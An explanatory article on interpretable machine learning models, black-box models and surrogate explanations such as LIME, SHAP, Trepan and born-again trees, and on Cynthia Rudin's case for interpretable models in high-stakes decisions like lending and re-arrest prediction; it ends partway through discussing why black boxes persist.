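# Interpretable models, black boxes and surrogate explanations in high-stakes decisions

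## What are black-box models, interpretable models and surrogates?

A predictive model uses facts about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether police will rearrest a released prisoner. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models to help make decisions about people. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card. Others combine so many calculations that no one can follow how they reach a prediction, and some are trade secrets. Researchers have proposed adding a readable model that either explains the unreadable model's predictions or makes some of the predictions itself. Other researchers would rather not use an unreadable model at all when the stakes are high.

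In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) describe the explanations different people want when a bank uses a model to recommend which loan applications to approve. A rejected applicant wants to know the main reasons for the decision and what would reverse it. The loan officer wants to check that a particular recommendation is justified, perhaps by looking at similar applicants and what happened to them. A regulator is less concerned with any one applicant than with whether the system as a whole complies with the law.

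One document is unlikely to satisfy all of them. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial regulation, cites guidance from insurance supervisors that auditors need fuller technical information than customers do. It also finds no agreed definition of explainability. US agencies define it by how a system turns inputs into outputs, which suits an auditor. The OECD's definition suits the applicant because it is about whether the people affected can understand how the result came about.

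### Learning from a table

The bank starts with a table of past loans. Each row is a loan, each column is a fact about the borrower (a *feature*), and another column, the *label*, records whether the borrower repaid. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call data tabular when every feature means something by itself, as age or the number of past strokes does, unlike a single pixel of a photograph.

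A learning algorithm searches for a model whose predictions fit the labels in the table. A model with enough parts can fit them too closely by simply memorising the rows, so analysts split the table in two. The algorithm fits the model to the *training set*, and the analysts then check it on the *test set*, which they held back. *Accuracy* is the share of predictions that match the true outcome, and analysts judge the model by its accuracy on the test set.

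Rudin and colleagues compare two decision trees for Monk 2, a classic practice dataset. CART, an algorithm from 1984, produced a tree with 16 end points that was right on 75.74% of the training rows and 69.44% of the test rows, which were new to it. GOSDT, a newer algorithm that searches for the best balance between accuracy and size, produced a tree with nine end points that was right on 81.07% and 73.15%. The smaller tree was more accurate on both sets. One small dataset isn't enough to tell whether simple models generally keep up with complex ones, but it shows that a bigger model isn't always more accurate.

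Accuracy can also flatter a model. If 90% of borrowers repay, a "model" that approves everybody is 90% accurate and useless.

### Two senses of "black box"

Three families of model do much of the complex prediction on tables:

- A random forest is a collection of decision trees, often hundreds, each trained on a random sample of the rows; the prediction is their vote or average.
- Boosted trees are small trees that an algorithm adds one at a time, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones left.
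- A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function between layers.

None of these is necessarily secret. An analyst can read any tree in a forest, but nobody can keep five hundred trees in mind and explain why the vote came out as it did.

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, proprietary, or both. Her example of a model that is probably only proprietary is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. Experts designed it without standard machine learning, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if the company published the formula.

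Complexity and secrecy call for different remedies. Publishing a secret model would let outsiders examine it, but would not make it any less complicated. If a complicated model is open, outsiders know which features go in and can run experiments on it. If a model is secret, they may not be able to submit even one test case. Rudin points out that outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret model, which gives its owner a reason to make it complicated.

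### Four kinds of interpretable model

An interpretable model, or glass-box model, is one whose designers have restricted its form so that people can follow how it computes each prediction. Rudin doubts that any all-purpose definition is possible, because what people can follow depends on the field. For tabular data the restriction is usually on size. Rudin and colleagues write the training problem as a search for the model *f* that minimises

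average error of *f* on the training rows + *C* × (interpretability penalty of *f*),

sometimes with hard limits as well. The penalty might count the rules in a list or the end points of a tree, and *C* is the price of each. At a price of 0.01 per rule, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

A **rule list** is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction. Rudin prints one that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years:

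1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

That is the entire model, and anyone can apply it by hand or dispute it. A defence lawyer could quickly find, for example, that it predicts an arrest for a man of 23 with three prior offences but not for a man of 24 with the same record.

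A **decision tree** has branch points, each of which tests a condition, and end points (*leaves*) that hold the predictions. Rules and trees are close relatives, and the list above makes exactly the same predictions as this tree:

- More than three prior offences: predict arrest.
- Three or fewer prior offences:
  - Aged 18 to 20:
    - male: predict arrest
    - female: predict no arrest
  - Aged 21 to 23:
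    - two or three prior offences: predict arrest
    - none or one: predict no arrest
  - Aged 24 or over: predict no arrest.

A **scoring system** assigns a few whole-number points and compares the total with a threshold. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A patient screens positive if the total is above 1.

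| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | a further 2 |
| Female | −6 |

A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so she screens positive. The table also shows how much the last row matters, since a man needs two points from the other rows to screen positive and a woman needs eight. Some scoring systems convert the total into a probability. The system for predicting re-arrest within three years in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* gives probabilities from 11.9% at −1 points to 95.3% at 4 points.

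An **additive model** replaces the points with curves. Each feature has its own curve, and the model adds up the heights:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, f₁ is the curve for the first feature, and E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of yes. The function g converts that probability to a scale on which the features' contributions can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds. Rudin and colleagues show such a model for diabetes, with one curve for blood glucose in a tolerance test and others for the remaining features. In an invented example, a patient's baseline is −1.0, glucose adds 1.4, body mass index adds 0.3 and age subtracts 0.2. The sum is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 62%. A reader can see at once that glucose contributed most. Some additive models include a few terms for pairs of features,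 which analysts draw as heat maps. The explainable boosting machine, a leading kind of additive model, builds its curves by boosting, the step-by-step method also used to build boosted trees.

Interpretable models differ in how people can read them. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) benchmark sixteen interpretable methods in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They class decision trees as models that a person can simulate from start to finish, and explainable boosting machines as decomposable, meaning that a person can inspect and understand each part. They decline to rank the different kinds by interpretability because they see no objective way to compare a tree with a set of curves.

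A model's form does not guarantee that it is interpretable. A decision tree with ten thousand leaves is a black box in practice, although how much that matters depends on who is reading it. Rudin describes a loan model made of many separate grounds for denial, one of which might be "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". Even if the model had hundreds of such grounds, the bank could show an applicant the one that applied as a complete and correct reason for the denial, but an auditor would still have to read all of them.

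### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

A *surrogate* is a simple model that imitates the outputs of a black box. Its *fidelity* is how closely its outputs agree with the black box's, whether or not either model is right. Accuracy is a separate measure, applicable to both models, of how well a model's outputs match the real world.

A surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with the black box constrain each other only loosely. Suppose a black box gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and the surrogate agrees with it on 90. The surrogate's accuracy is 70% if all ten disagreements are on cases the black box got right, and 90%, higher than the black box's own accuracy, if they are all on cases it got wrong.

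*Faithfulness* is a harder standard than fidelity. An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons on which the model's output actually depends, and perfect agreement with the model does not establish that. For example, a secret model might deny a loan to everyone with an income below some cut-off, and in the bank's records those people might be exactly the residents of one district. A surrogate with the rule "deny residents of that district" would match the model on every row, so its fidelity would be 100%, but it would give the wrong reason for the denials. A resident who got a pay rise that took them above the cut-off would now qualify, but the surrogate's rule implies that they could qualify only by moving out of the district.

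Rudin gives the example of models that predict re-arrest. Most of them use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly, but both features correlate with race in the datasets she has worked with. A surrogate could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would get a false and inflammatory idea of how the model works.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes decision accuracy from explanation accuracy. An explanation can correctly describe how a system arrived at a wrong answer. According to the report, researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

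An interpretable model that makes the decision itself has no such gap, because the rules people read are the ones used to calculate the result. It can still be inaccurate, and it can mislead people who take it as an account of cause and effect. The apnoea table, for example, shows what would change a patient's score, which may differ from what would change the patient's health.

### Explaining a black box or replacing it

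In the first way of pairing models, the black box makes every decision and the readable model explains. This is a *post-hoc explanation*, one that a separate method produces after training. To build a surrogate, an analyst fits a simple model to the black box's outputs in place of the true labels. A *global surrogate* covers the whole range of inputs and would suit the regulator or a bank executive. A *local surrogate* covers the neighbourhood of one case and would suit the applicant. (Some post-hoc methods involve no surrogate at all, such as showing the loan officer similar past applicants.)

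A model's form does not show whether the model makes decisions itself or approximates another model that does. Phillips and colleagues observe that a logistic regression, a weighted sum of features that yields a probability, can be an interpretable model in its own right or an approximation to an opaque one. The list of weights looks the same whether the weights produced the decision or were derived afterwards.

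In the second pairing, the readable model makes some of the decisions. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, reason that a black box with the best overall accuracy may not be the best on every case, since some cases are easy. In their rule-based version, a case goes first to a set of rules for "yes", then to a set of rules for "no", and reaches the black box only if no rule applies. A bank might use rules to approve applicants with long, clean credit histories and deny those with repeated defaults, and leave the rest to the black box.

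Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, state the general form. A hybrid consists of a simple model h_s, a complex model h_c and a region Ω of possible cases. For a case x,

prediction(x) = h_s(x) if x lies in Ω, and h_c(x) otherwise.

The *coverage* of the hybrid is the share of cases that fall in Ω. Both papers call this share "transparency". The system is just a black box when coverage is zero and just an interpretable model when coverage is one. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models.

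Some writers call the simple model a surrogate in either arrangement. Wang and Lin call theirs a "substitute" and stress that it is not an explainer. If the bank uses a surrogate, it can give every applicant a list of reasons, but those reasons may be wrong because another model made the decision. If it uses a hybrid, applicants in the covered region get the exact rule that decided their case, and the rest get a black-box decision. The bank could add a surrogate for the rest, as Wang and Lin suggest, and then only those applicants would get reasons that might not be faithful to the model that decided their case. A bad surrogate gives someone a false explanation without changing the decision, whereas a bad rule in a hybrid can lead the bank to refuse someone a loan.

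## How does a surrogate explain a black box, and can the match be exact?

A bank that keeps its black box and wants a readable account of it can train a second model on the first one's outputs. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, published an algorithm for this in 1995. They called it Trepan, and it turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. The basic recipe for a global surrogate is short:

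1. Query: run every row of the training table through the black box and record the output.
2. Relabel: replace each true label with that output. A borrower who repaid, but whom the black box would have refused, now counts as a refusal.
3. Fit: train a small decision tree on the relabelled table.
4. Check: run rows that the tree has not seen through both models and count how often they agree. That share is the fidelity.

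None of these steps requires a look inside the black box, so the recipe works on any model that the analyst can query.

An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data at the lower splits, because each split divides the rows again, and the lowest may rest on only a handful. Trepan can fill the gap with randomly generated cases, which it has the network classify. For a branch covering people with incomes under 30,000 and at least two missed payments, it generates cases that meet those conditions. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each split. However, it draws each feature separately, so some of the generated cases combine values that no real person has.

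Trepan also decides which end point of the tree to split next by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. If 30% of cases reach an end point and the tree agrees with the network on 80% of them, the score is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Trepan splits that end point before one that 5% of cases reach with 50% agreement, which scores 0.025. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 branch points. They warned that in some domains only a very large tree would describe the network closely.

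They tested Trepan on four datasets and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree from the true labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

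The trees that imitated the network were more accurate than those trained on the original labels, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. This is probably because the network had already smoothed out some of the noise in the labels and Trepan could get as many extra labels as needed. Trepan's trees were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, Trepan's tree had 10 branch points and C4.5's had 155. A Trepan branch point can test several conditions at once ("at least two of these three"), but even counting every condition, the totals were 36 for Trepan and 155 for C4.5.

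*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) builds on this idea with TREPAC, which uses learning theory to estimate how many queries and branch points the tree needs.

### What a fidelity score can hide

Take a black box that is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a surrogate that agrees with it on 920. On the other 80, exactly one of the two models is right, because there are only two possible answers. If the black box is wrong on *x* of those 80, the number of cases the surrogate gets right is

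900 − (80 − *x*) + *x* = 820 + 2*x*.

Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 80, the surrogate's accuracy can be anything from 82% to 98%.

The disagreements may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose 40 of the 80 concern a group of 100 people, say applicants under 21. Agreement is then 60% in that group and 95.6% among the other 900, but the overall figure is still 92%. In the worst case, all 80 fall in that group, and agreement is 20% there and 100% among everyone else. The bank can only detect this by calculating fidelity for each group.

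An investigator who wants to know why a black box makes mistakes needs a surrogate that makes the same mistakes. *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts rule lists from neural networks, therefore also reports fidelity separately for the test cases that the network got wrong. Craven and Shavlik did not report this figure, but it can be calculated from their averages using the formula above. On the promoter data, where the task is to predict whether a stretch of DNA switches on a gene, their tree reproduced only about 40% of the network's errors. The figure was just under 60% on the protein-coding data and about 83% on the voting data. The promoter tree therefore could not explain most of the network's errors, because it did not make them.

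High agreement can also occur by chance when one answer is common. If the black box and the surrogate each approve 80% of applicants, they would agree on 68% of them even if their decisions were independent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Here, the observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75.

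In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules that imitate tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables that predict on a new table from its examples. A rule had to match the network at 0.8 or better, give probabilities that correlated with the network's at 0.85 or better, come within three percentage points of its accuracy, and hold up in an experiment on the network's internals. For a network called TabPFNv2, the rule was a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by how much attention one late layer pays to each. When the researchers flattened those weights, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, so the network does depend on them. The rule passed all four tests on 40 of 49 datasets, and a different rule for a rival network passed on 43. Biloš and colleagues still present the rules as descriptions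 of input-output behaviour, not of the internal computation. An applicant couldn't use the rules, because the weights come from inside the network.

This standard is stricter than most, and researchers have not agreed on one. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose or use measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 kinds.

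### Explaining a single decision

A tree that describes how the black box treats everybody is of little use to a rejected applicant, especially if it fits worst for applicants like them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a new surrogate for each case. LIME generates variations on the applicant's data, gets the black box's output for each, gives the closest variations the most weight, and fits a linear model with only a few features. The model's coefficients are the explanation. They might be −0.21 for two missed payments and −0.12 for a short credit history.

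Formally, for a case *x* and a black box *f*, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity and L is the weighted error of the imitation:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here *z* is one of the variations, *z′* is a simplified version of it that people can understand (such as which words a text contains), and D is the distance between *x* and *z*. The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With σ = 1, a variation at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 gets 0.02, so the second has little effect on the surrogate.

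In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues replace the penalty with a limit of K features. LIME first picks the K features using the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 variations of the input, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the method's main weakness, which is that a faithful linear model may not exist if the black box's output curves or jumps sharply even close to the applicant. They suggest measuring the fit on the generated variations and showing it to the user. They also note that a good local fit doesn't imply a good global one, because a feature that matters a lot for one applicant may hardly matter for most.

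SHAP instead divides a prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the black box's average prediction and reveal the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected prediction. The size of each change can depend on the order, so they average over all possible orders.

Suppose the average predicted chance of repayment is 70%. Knowing only this applicant's income lowers it to 50%, knowing only the missed payments lowers it to 60%, and knowing both lowers it to 30%. If income comes first, it accounts for 20 points and the missed payments for 20. If the missed payments come first, they account for 10 and income for 30. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of −25 points for income and −15 for missed payments, which add up to the full 40-point drop.

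Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only way to divide a prediction additively among features that has three properties. The contributions sum to the model's actual prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also show that a LIME-style regression gives the same values if it uses a particular set of weights.

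The exact calculation covers every subset of features, and 20 features have about a million subsets, so most software approximates the result. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, so, like Trepan, it can produce combinations of features that no real person could have.

SHAP values always add up to the prediction, but they don't show what would happen if the applicant changed something. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of income is its weight multiplied by the gap between the applicant's income and the average. An applicant with exactly average income gets a value of zero for income, even if a small raise would be enough to get the loan.

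### What a closer match costs

The obvious way to improve a surrogate is to make it bigger. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives some idea of how much a small tree leaves out. On a US survey with 4,000 respondents, a readable tree explained 28% of the variation in household income and an ensemble of 500 boosted trees explained 55%. (That tree learned from the survey and not from the ensemble, so the gap is only a rough guide to how well a tree of that size could imitate it.)

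A surrogate can imitate a black box very well if its size isn't limited. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports a tool that converts a tabular foundation model into a tree ensemble or a small neural network for one particular dataset, with performance close to the original's. The copy is meant to be faster, but it is also a black box, so a bank that used it as an explanation would still have a model it couldn't interpret.

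For local surrogates, the size of the neighbourhood matters as much as the size of the model. For example, a black box might approve everyone with an income of at least 40,000 and refuse everyone else, including an applicant who earns 38,000. An analyst fits a straight line to the black box's decisions for incomes spread evenly around 38,000. If the incomes range up to 1,000 either side, every decision is a refusal and the line is flat, so income appears not to matter. If they range up to 3,000 either side, each extra 1,000 of income appears to add 14 percentage points to the chance of approval. At 10,000 either side it appears to add 7 points, and at 30,000 about 2.5. Each line is the best fit over its own range, but none of them shows the cut-off at 40,000.

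Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, argue that LIME's default neighbourhood is too wide to count as local. Its width, σ, defaults to three-quarters of the square root of the number of features, or about 2.7 for a wine dataset with 13. On that dataset, LIME's imitation of a random forest had a typical error of 0.376 in predicted probability at the default width, compared with 0.041 at a σ of 0.1.

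They also modified LIME to create HF-LIME, which draws its variations directly from the neighbourhood, whereas LIME draws them from all over and then gives distant ones less weight. HF-LIME also fits a curve instead of a straight line. At the default width, these changes reduced the error on the wine forest to 0.065. Averaged over the experiments, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that samples the same way but fits straight lines.

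A bent line, however, takes longer to fit, and the applicant has to read more than one number per feature. A narrow neighbourhood makes the explanation more accurate but covers a smaller range of changes, possibly too small to include any change the applicant could usefully make.

A third approach leaves the surrogate alone and changes the black box. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained neural networks to be easy for small trees to imitate. At intervals during training they fitted a tree to the network's current outputs and counted how many tests an average case passes through in that tree. Training then minimised

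prediction error + λ × average number of tests.

Standard network training requires knowing how a small change in each weight would affect this total, and fitting a tree doesn't show that. So Wu and colleagues trained a second, small network to estimate the number of tests from the main network's weights, and used that estimate as the penalty. On a speech task, one pass through the data took 3,977 seconds with this method, compared with 2,116 for ordinary training. Updating the second network only every 25 passes cut the average to 2,191 seconds.

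AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For intensive-care patients with sepsis, networks whose trees needed only 2 to 10 tests had AUCs 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks with standard penalties and equally short trees, and also scored higher than single trees trained directly on the data. But these higher scores are the networks' scores, and the short trees are still separate models. Across twelve prediction tasks, the tree agreed with its network on between 81% and 93% of test cases.

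The 81% agreement was for predicting death in hospital. Wu and colleagues showed trees to a specialist in sepsis, who found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital gave a high risk to some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk to some who had it, which led to hypotheses about what was missing from the data. That result is useful if the network made the same predictions. But the tree and the network disagreed on nearly a fifth of cases (measured on a somewhat smaller network), so the odd predictions may have come from the tree. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the general problem that, when an explanation looks wrong, people can't reliably tell whether the fault lies in the explanation or in the model.

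*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) does something similar for local explanations. For each training case, its method, ExpO, generates nearby points, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there, and adds the linear model's error to the training penalty. The network learns to be nearly linear close to each case, so LIME's linear explanations can fit it more closely. On seven regression datasets and one of hospital deaths, the main version of ExpO reduced the explanations' error by at least about a quarter in most comparisons, and often by more than half, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly.

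They also tested whether people could use the explanations. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, guided by the explanation. The 54 participants whose results counted took an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with an ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO's, 11 chose the ordinary model's and 15 had no preference. Some who preferred the ordinary model seem to have liked its unpredictability because a random jump sometimes landed on the target.

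The extra computing grows roughly with the cube of the number of features. A version that varies one feature at a time avoids this but gives up some of the improvement. Training for one kind of explanation may also not help with another. Plumb and colleagues found that small decision trees are hard for LIME to explain, since a tree is made of jumps like the income cut-off above. Only the owner of a black box can retrain it, so an outside auditor has to take the model as it is. Retraining also produces a different model, which may decide some cases differently.

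### Turning a forest into one tree

For random forests there is a way to remove the mismatch completely. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, convert a forest into a single decision tree that gives the same answer for every possible input, including inputs that nobody has ever recorded. (The name comes from a 1996 method that produced approximate copies.)

An exact match is possible because a forest contains a finite number of cut-offs. Together they divide the space of possible cases into boxes. Each tree gives the same answer for every case in a box, so the majority vote can't change within it. But the number of boxes is a problem, since a forest with four cut-offs on each of ten features has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

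*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) describes a crude way to convert a set of voting trees into a single tree. The method attaches a copy of the second tree to every end point of the first, then a copy of the third to every end point of the result, and so on, and finally labels each end point with the majority vote. Ten trees with eight end points each could produce a tree with 8¹⁰ end points, which is over a billion.

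Vidal and colleagues look for the smallest tree instead. Write Φ(R) for the depth of the shallowest exact tree for a region R. If the forest gives one answer throughout R, then Φ(R) = 0. Otherwise

Φ(R) = the minimum, over all possible splits of R, of 1 + max(Φ(left part), Φ(right part)).

The algorithm solves small regions, stores the answers and combines them, skipping splits that cannot improve on the best tree found so far. Both this problem and the problem of checking that a given tree matches the forest are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly. In the experiments, running time grew exponentially with the number of features. For a breast cancer dataset with nine features, finding the tree with the fewest end points took 23 minutes. A faster method that guarantees a match but not the smallest size took about a second, and its tree had 48% more end points.

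The forests in the main experiments were small, with ten trees of at most three levels each. These are the average numbers of end points:

| Dataset | Whole forest | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest end points | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| HTRU2 | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
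| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |
| Average | 51 | 567 | 227 | 33 |

Whether anyone can read the exact tree depends on the dataset. A tree with 12 end points fits easily on a page. The re-arrest tree, with 37, would take some patience, but a defendant could trace their own case through it in about nine steps. A tree with 890 is too large for anyone to read. On average, the exact tree had over four times as many end points as the forest it replaced. Forests in ordinary use often have hundreds of trees, usually deeper than these.

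Much of the exact tree's size comes from reproducing the forest's answers for people who don't exist, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues therefore pruned every split that had no training rows on one side, which produced the last column of the table. Average accuracy on test data barely changed, from 80.4% to 80.3%, but the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest, so it is an ordinary surrogate. On the breast cancer data, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the pruned tree and the forest must have disagreed on some test patients.

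When the exact tree is small enough, it gives the right answer to every what-if question, because it matches the forest on hypothetical applicants as well as real ones. No approximate surrogate can do this. The exact tree is an exception to Rudin's claim that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, although a bank that has such a tree could use it instead of the forest.

The match covers only the final yes or no, so a lender that sets interest rates from the share of trees voting "yes" would lose the information it needs. In *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) preserve the probabilities exactly by shrinking each tree in a boosted ensemble to its simplest equivalent form. For many ensembles of shallow trees, this removed more than 15% of the end points. The smaller ensemble takes less computing to run but is still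 too big to read. For neural networks, Vidal and colleagues think an exact conversion typically can't be achieved.

Even a tree that matches a black box exactly can give a misleading reason for a prediction. The decision tree for re-arrest in Broward County first splits people by whether they have more than three prior offences. A man of 19 with one prior offence falls in the "three or fewer" branch, where the tree predicts arrest because he is male and aged 18 to 20. His path through the tree gives the reasons as "three or fewer prior offences, aged 18 to 20, male". But the tree predicts arrest for a man of 19 whatever his record, so the number of prior offences doesn't affect his result. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) proposes rewriting the tree as the shortest set of conditions that lead to a "yes". All trees that make the same predictions then reduce to the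 same set, and the man's explanation becomes "aged 18 to 20 and male".

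## What is Rudin's argument, and where is it disputed?

A surrogate can match a black box closely and occasionally exactly, but even an exact copy can give a misleading reason. Cynthia Rudin's answer is to stop using the black box. She makes the case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which she posted in 2018 and published in 2019. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

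1. People who make, check or live with a high-stakes decision need to know how the model reached its prediction.
2. A black box with a separate explanation does not reliably tell them.
3. An interpretable model does, because its explanation is the calculation itself.
4. For many high-stakes problems, a careful analyst can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the black box.
5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use an interpretable model wherever an equally accurate one exists.

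This conclusion is milder than the title. Rudin allows that some field might need a complete black box for a high-stakes decision, but says she has not encountered such a case in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk. She also accepts black boxes as a research tool, for instance to find out how accurate predictions can get. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and a co-author rule out black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary" and doubt that they ever are.

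Rudin's argument creates a presumption in favor of interpretable models, which a developer can rebut by showing that no interpretable model performs as well as the black box. It doesn't settle how much accuracy to give up when the black box is clearly better. Rudin has never needed a black box, but she specializes in building interpretable models, and an ordinary bank might not manage the same.

### Five objections to explained black boxes

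Rudin's first objection is to the belief that readable models must be less accurate. DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated this belief in a funding call with a chart that had no data behind it and no scales on its axes. Rudin replies with a project to predict electrical failures in New York City. Its messy records included free-text repair tickets, cable accounts going back to the 1890s and results from a new manhole inspection programme. When the data was left unchanged, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were small ones with meaningful features.

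That is one project, described by someone who worked on it. Post-hoc explanations can also expose bad data. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives the example of a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies until LIME showed that it relied on the snow in the background. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared in images from one type of machine. She concedes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem.

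The second objection is that explanations are unfaithful to the black box. Most of the philosophical replies discussed here concern this objection, and it needs a longer discussion than the other four.

Third, an explanation can leave out so much that it explains nothing. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Researchers often print only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label can look much the same. A list of important features has a similar gap. An applicant who learns that income mattered most still doesn't know what income would have been enough.

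Fourth, people often have information that the model lacks. A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests, but with a black box it is hard to tell how far that should raise the risk score. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could learn it from a published list of inputs, so that part of the complaint is about secrecy, not complexity. Deciding how much to adjust the score is harder. With a points table, judges can at least compare the missing fact with facts that earn one point, although they still can't read the right adjustment from the table.

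Fifth, a complicated procedure gives people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the share of forms with at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%,

compared with about 3% for a rule list that needs only age, sex and number of prior offences. This is a good argument for using few inputs, but it applies equally to an interpretable model with 130 of them. Rudin adds that when something goes wrong, the analyst now has two models to troubleshoot, the black box and its explanation.

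### Why black boxes persist

Rudin gives three reasons why organisations use black boxes anyway, and the first is profit. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could do the calculation themselves. The company also doesn't necessarily suffer the consequences of its mistakes. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company's proprietary model. The ratings were good when those from other models were dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders couldn't find out what had gone wrong. Rudin compares the incentives with those of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

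Defenders of secrecy say it stops people from gaming the score. Rudin answers that a well-designed score rewards only real improvement, so an applicant who raises their credit score also becomes a better risk. This answer seems incomplete because, as she notes in an appendix, a model can predict well even if its features don't cause the outcome. An applicant could raise their score by changing a feature that only correlates with repayment, such as the type of account they hold, without becoming more likely to repay.

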